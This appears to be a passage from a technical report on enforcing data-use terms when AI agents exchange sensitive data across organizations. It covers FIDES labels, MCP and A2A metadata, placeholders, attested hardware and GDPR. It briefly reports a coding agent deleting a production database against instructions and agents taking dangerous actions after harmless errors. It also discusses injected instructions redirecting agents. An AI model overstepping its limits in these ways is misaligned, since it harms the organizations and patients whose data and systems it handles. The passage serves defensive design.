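At the end of 2026, the insurer can install software that checks labels before its own agents act, and it can attach terms of use to data it sends to the clinic. But neither of the two main protocols for connecting agents requires the clinic's software to follow those terms, so the insurer has to rely on a contract, send less data, or control the software that processes the data at the clinic.

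### Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes FIDES as middleware, which is software that runs before and after each tool call. In documentation from June 2026, Microsoft described the feature as experimental and offered it only for Python, with a .NET version planned. Developers turn it on by adding one configuration object to an agent.

Each piece of content has a trust label and a confidentiality label. The trust label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is public, private or "user identity", which covers personal data and passwords. When an agent combines content, the result gets the stricter label of each kind.

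These levels are much coarser than a reader list. A "private" label can keep the medical report out of a public channel, but it can't record that Ben may read it and Dee may not. If the agent emails them both with the same tool, the tool's limit applies equally to both. The labels also have no place for a purpose or an expiry date, so the insurer would have to write its own checks for those.

Developers using the framework label by hand the data that each tool returns, preferably item by item. They also mark which tools must not run once the agent has read untrusted content, and set the highest confidentiality level that each tool may send. If the insurer labeled medical reports "user identity" and limited outside email to "public", an agent that had read a report could not email the clinic. The developer can have the software ask a person in such cases instead of blocking the email.

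Mistakes are most likely where someone forgets a label. By default, the software treats an unlabeled tool result as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this as failing closed, which is true for trust but not for confidentiality. If nobody labels a medical records tool, a diagnosis from it counts as public. The trust check might still stop an email containing the diagnosis, but only if the email tool refuses to run after the agent has read untrusted content.

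A tool can also copy the labels of its inputs to its output. This works for a tool that summarizes text, but not for one that looks up a sensitive report by a file number that isn't itself sensitive. The insurer could change the default label to private, but then even the clinic's opening hours would be restricted until someone labeled them.

### Fields for terms of use in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its *Overview* (2026) specifies a general metadata field, "_meta", in which the agent's side (the client) or the tool's side (the server) can put extra information. The standard reserves names within this field for things like the protocol version, progress updates and request tracing, but none for sensitivity or terms of use.

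Some other fields look closer to usage restrictions than they are:

- "cacheScope", which the Model Context Protocol (2026) added in July, tells shared intermediaries whether they may store a response. It covers lists of tools and documents that a client reads directly, but not the results of tool calls.
- "ttlMs" indicates how long a stored response stays fresh. It doesn't require anyone to delete the response afterward.
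- "audience" names roles in the conversation, such as the user or the model, and can't hold a list like {Ana, Ben, Cy}. The official Model Context Protocol software library describes it as optional information about how to use or display content.

MCP also has annotations that describe tools, such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. In a March post, the protocol's maintainers said these annotations are hints that clients must not trust unless they trust the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They recommend network controls or isolated environments for anything that needs a guarantee. GitHub and OpenAI have proposed annotations for trust and sensitivity, but Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still listed the proposal as a draft in mid-2026. The group behind the charter was also still discussing whether tool results should have annotations. For a medical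 report, an annotation on the result matters more than one on the tool, because the same tool can return both sensitive and harmless records.

Organizations can put their own labels in the metadata field without waiting for a standard. Microsoft does this in prototypes, where labels can include lists of permitted readers. GitHub's MCP server can now label its results if the user turns the feature on, and GitHub's command-line agent has an experimental setting that checks those labels for only some of the server's tools. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) puts the check in a gateway that sits between agents and tools and intercepts every MCP call.

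All of these work only when the receiving software can interpret the labels. As the MCP maintainers point out, an ordinary client won't read a metadata key it doesn't recognize. If the insurer adds "delete after 30 days" under its own key, a clinic using standard software can receive a valid message and never process the condition.

MCP's July version also made the protocol stateless, so a server must not rely on information from earlier requests on the same connection. Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that servers give the agent an explicit identifier when several calls need to share information. For the insurer, a restriction stated in one call doesn't automatically cover the next, so each call needs the label itself or an identifier that leads to it.

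### Fields for terms of use in A2A

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents that different organizations may run. Its maintainers froze version 1.0 in March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Under the A2A specification, agents may be opaque to each other, so the insurer should not expect to inspect how the clinic's agent stores or uses a report.

A2A does not appear to have a standard field for sensitivity or terms of use either, but organizations can add one through an extension. According to Aion, a software vendor, both messages and finished results can carry an extension's metadata. Each agent also publishes a card describing itself, which can list the extensions it supports, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1.

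An agent can also declare an extension required. Under A2A guidance from 2025, before version 1.0, such an agent should reject any request from a caller that doesn't activate the extension. This helps the insurer only in one direction:

| Who makes the request | What the insurer can do |
|---|---|
| The clinic's agent asks the insurer's agent for the report | Require the extension and reject callers that don't activate it |
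| The insurer's agent sends the report to the clinic's agent | Read the clinic's card first and decide whether to send |

The same guidance advises against requiring an extension that only adds data, and a simple sensitivity label would probably count as one. A terms-of-use extension would need to change how the two agents make requests, for example by having the clinic's agent accept the terms before it receives the report. Even then, activating the extension would show only that the clinic's software supports the format, not that the clinic deletes anything.

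*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries? (2026)* lists 20 failures between agents, including scope distortion, in which a handoff omits, changes or broadens a restriction that came with the original authority. The paper suggests fixing this in both the protocol and the model, which seems right because a model can fail to follow a restriction even when the protocol carries it.

### What changes when data reaches the clinic

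Reid and colleagues call it a "data obligation failure" when data reaches another organization without the permissions and duties attached to it, such as customer consent or a confidentiality agreement. The sender can't undo the transfer or control what the recipient's agent does next. Any remedy depends on cooperation, a contract dispute or the law, all of which take much longer than an agent takes to act.

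The insurer's options for enforcement depend on its relationship with the recipient. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organization, agents whose organizations have agreed on shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. The insurer can enforce labels throughout its own system. With a regular partner clinic, it can negotiate rules and test the two systems together. With a clinic that its agent just found online, it can control little beyond what it sends.

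Organizations that share rules also need to define their terms the same way. Reid and colleagues warn that two organizations can use the same field to mean different things. The clinic might treat "delete" as removing a report from its active records, while the insurer expects the backups to be removed too. Both systems could then report success while a copy remained.

Several of the recommended safeguards work before any data leaves the insurer. The insurer can keep a separate context for each outside organization, so details meant for one clinic don't appear in a message to another. It can also filter outgoing messages for identifiers and test for leaks in conversations as long as its real ones. The insurer and a clinic can map which data should pass between them and agree in advance how to respond to a leak.

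### Four ways to protect data at the clinic

These options run roughly from the weakest to the strongest control over what the clinic can do with the insurer's data.

| Option | What the clinic receives | What the insurer has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and audit | The full report | The clinic's honesty and competence | Legal work and regular inspections |
| Placeholders | Only the fields it may have | The clinic, for those fields | Structured data and a substitution service |
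| Questions and answers | Answers, without the report | The clinic, for those answers | A service that stays online and limits questions |
| Attested hardware | An encrypted report that only approved software can open | The chip maker and the approved software | Suitable machines and a review of every update |

#### Contract and audit

A contract can cover every kind of restriction, including what the data may be used for, but it works mainly by penalizing breaches. The insurer and the clinic could agree that only doctors treating the patient may read the report, that the clinic won't forward it, and that the insurer may inspect the clinic's records.

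Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log that shows tampering, in which each organization signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the organization to its account, though it doesn't prove that an action happened. If the clinic signed an entry saying it had deleted the report and an inspector later found a copy, the clinic could hardly deny having made the claim. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that MCP now has a standard way to trace one request across several systems, which should make separate logs easier to match. A trace wouldn't reveal a copy made outside those systems.

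Agreements also change. Suppose the two organizations' agents renegotiate the appointment date, and the new version doesn't mention deletion. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents (2026)* proposes that an amendment must account for the existing agreement even if its author leaves out an obligation. Under that rule, the 30-day deletion limit would still apply unless someone with the authority to change it had done so.

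#### Placeholders

With placeholder substitution, the insurer's agent never handles the real values. It might write, "Please book PATIENT_NAME for TREATMENT on DATE." A separate program stores the values and, before the message is sent, fills in only those the recipient is allowed to receive.

| Placeholder | Message to the clinic's booking desk | Message to the treating doctor |
|---|---|---|
| PATIENT_NAME | Real name | Real name |
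| DATE | Real date | Real date |
| TREATMENT | "an appointment" | Real treatment |
| DIAGNOSIS | Left out | Real diagnosis |

An injected instruction can't make the agent reveal a value it has never received. It might still make the agent address the message to the wrong person, so the program itself has to check who the recipient is rather than accept the agent's description. The MCP standard similarly advises against basing security decisions on the names that clients and servers give themselves.

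Placeholders, like the compiled duties that Lee and Lee tested, suit structured forms better than free text such as a doctor's letter. If the choice of clinic depends on the diagnosis, another program must choose the clinic or give the agent a limited answer, as the second model does in FIDES. The clinic receives the real values, so the insurer still needs a contract that covers them.

#### Keeping the report and answering questions

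The insurer can keep the report and answer the clinic's questions about it. For example, the clinic's agent might ask whether the policy covers a treatment, and the insurer's software could return a signed "yes". Reid and colleagues describe a similar method that uses cryptography to certify that a buyer has enough money without revealing the account balance. Distributed Sentinel's yes-or-no checks between departments also leave the underlying records in place.

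Because the report stays with the insurer, withdrawing consent can take effect at the clinic's next question. The insurer can also delete the report on time without the clinic's help, although the clinic may keep the answers.

The insurer has to limit the questions as well as the size of each answer, since ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one diagnosis out of 1,024. A short list of approved questions is safer than letting the clinic's agent ask anything. But such a list won't be enough for a doctor who needs to read the full history before operating, so this option works better for confirming coverage than for treating the patient.

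#### Attested hardware

Attested hardware lets the insurer verify which software will process the report before releasing it. It could work as follows:

1. The clinic starts an approved program in a protected area of a processor, where the rest of the machine can't read its memory.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the chip maker has certified.
3. The insurer verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it approved.
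4. If they match, the insurer sends the program a key to decrypt the report.

The approved program could then show the report only to certain doctors, block its export and destroy the key after 30 days, leaving any remaining encrypted copies unreadable. Of the four options, only this one lets software enforce the insurer's terms on the full report after it arrives. If the clinic needs just one answer, though, keeping the report at the insurer exposes less of it.

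The fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is well written. If the program contains a language model, the insurer learns which model is running, but not how it will respond to an injected instruction. A label-checking guard would have to be part of the approved program. Each update changes the fingerprint, so the insurer would have to review the new version before the clinic could use it. The clinic also has physical access to the machine, so a determined attacker there has more ways to attack the chip, and a doctor who can read the report on a screen can photograph it.

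This would probably be too much work for a small clinic handling a single appointment. The insurer could use placeholders for the booking, answer questions about coverage, and send the full report, under a contract, only when the treating doctor needs it. Attested hardware makes more sense for a large partner that regularly processes many reports.

### Exact rules and rules that need judgment

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) compares rules by how precisely people can state them and how reliably software can enforce them. Ordinary code can apply a strict rule such as "remove Social Security numbers," but for a fuzzy rule such as "prevent hateful speech," a trained model may be the best tool available even though it makes mistakes.

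Baracaldo mainly objects to using a model where ordinary code would work. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because a developer writes the rule in a prompt and hopes the model follows it. One example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Baracaldo also cites an experiment in which agents encountered harmless errors, such as a missing file, and took dangerous actions in 64.7% of those runs. Prompts can still help an agent plan within the rules, but they shouldn't be the only thing enforcing a rule that code can check.

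Most of the insurer's restrictions are partly exact and partly a matter of judgment:

| Restriction | What software can check exactly | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Whether the address is on the list | Whether the list is right |
| Field | Whether the message includes the diagnosis field | Whether other text reveals the diagnosis |
| Date | Whether the 30 days have passed | Whether a law requires keeping the report longer |
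| Approval | Whether the approver agreed to this message | Whether the approver should have agreed |
| Purpose | Whether the claim is open and assigned to Ana | What Ana or her agent does with the report |
| Appropriateness | Whether a written rule covers the transfer | Whether the transfer fits the norms of healthcare |

Exact checks can also conflict. The insurer's terms may tell the clinic to delete the report after 30 days, while many countries require clinics to keep treatment records for years. Baracaldo notes that traditional access control has formal ways to resolve conflicts, including exceptions that let a doctor open a chart in an emergency. Much agent software instead picks the rule that most resembles the user's request, which would be a poor way to decide whether to delete a medical record. The insurer and the clinic should settle this in their contract, perhaps by exempting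 anything that becomes part of the patient's treatment record.

### Purpose limitation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organizations to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. They may not later process the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The law treats research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible if the organization applies suitable safeguards.

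For other new purposes, an organization generally needs the person's consent, a specific legal basis or a judgment that the new use is compatible with the original purpose. In judging compatibility, the organization has to consider the link between the two purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. Health data also need a separate legal justification. Using the report to check the same claim for fraud is therefore much easier to defend than using it to set the patient's next premium.

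No single database field can settle these questions. More generally, Baracaldo points out that people have to break regulations such as the GDPR into smaller rules before machines can enforce them. The insurer could turn its own decision into a rule that pricing agents may not open medical reports. Software can enforce that rule exactly, but it can't establish that the decision was legally correct.

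The law also requires organizations to be able to demonstrate compliance, and a log of declared purposes is weak evidence. Suppose Ana's agent opens the report and declares its purpose as "handle claim 17". The guard confirms that the claim is open and that Ana is responsible for it. The agent then saves a note, and a month later a pricing agent reads it. The declaration was truthful when the agent made it, but the insurer has still used the data for pricing.

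A declared purpose records only what the requester said at one moment. To show how the insurer used the data, the log would also have to cover later uses of the note and everything derived from it. Keeping claims notes out of the pricing agent's memory would help more than asking for a more detailed declaration, because it would remove an opportunity for misuse.

The clinic's legal role affects what the insurer can demand. If the clinic only processes data on the insurer's behalf, the GDPR requires a contract that limits the clinic to the insurer's documented instructions and provides for inspections and for deleting or returning the data when the work ends. A clinic that treats the patient usually decides for itself how to use her data, so it has its own legal duties and doesn't simply follow the insurer's instructions. Giving the clinic's agent a "for treatment" label doesn't determine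 which role the clinic has.

### Labeling old data

The insurer can start by labeling its old documents in bulk, based on settings it already has. GitHub's MCP server, for example, labels files from public repositories as public and untrusted, and files from private repositories as private and trusted. The insurer could similarly label everything in its claims archive "claims staff only".

Copying GitHub's rule exactly would be a mistake. A claims archive contains letters from clinics and other outsiders, so keeping it private doesn't make its contents trustworthy. Existing access lists can also be too broad, and they rarely record a purpose or a deletion date. Someone who knows the records has to make those decisions. Language models can help describe documents, but Thornton and colleagues found them unreliable at choosing who may receive one.

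To connect an existing MCP server through Microsoft's experimental gateway, developers also have to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy for the tool. An insurer with 40 tools would therefore have 120 descriptions, functions and policies to prepare and keep up to date.

Microsoft also suggests using MCP's existing annotations as a shortcut. The software could treat results from tools that reach the outside world as untrusted, and results from tools that require a login as private. This saves work but restricts some harmless data, and the MCP maintainers acknowledge that many servers have no annotations. Under the standard, clients should assume the worst about tools without annotations, but some do so more strictly than others.

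### How often people have to approve actions

Every overly strict label can trigger a request for human approval. In Trident's ReplanInject tests, FIDES asked for approval so often under attack that, at the same rate, 1,000 similar tasks a day would bring the insurer's staff roughly 1,200 to 1,500 requests. Ordinary claims work might need far fewer approvals, but that benchmark can't show how many.

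Microsoft acknowledges that constant approvals make people less vigilant. Its Agent Framework shows the person which tool and label caused an approval request, but it doesn't yet fully explain how the labels led to it. Label creep could also make one clinic letter trigger several requests, although the framework should prevent some of these by hiding untrusted text in variables by default.

There seem to be no public field data on the main burdens of running these systems. Microsoft's documentation and its account of the prototypes give no figures on how long companies spend labeling, how often labels are missing or wrong, or how many approvals employees handle in a day. It is also unclear how often outside organizations honor the terms they receive. Experiments with simulated users who approve everything can't provide this information.

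The insurer can measure some of these drawbacks itself. The Agent Framework has a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, so the insurer could run it for a few weeks and count the actions it would have stopped. It could then review a sample of those actions to see which were legitimate. The trial wouldn't reveal data that the software wrongly treats as public, so someone would also have to check a sample of the actions it allowed.
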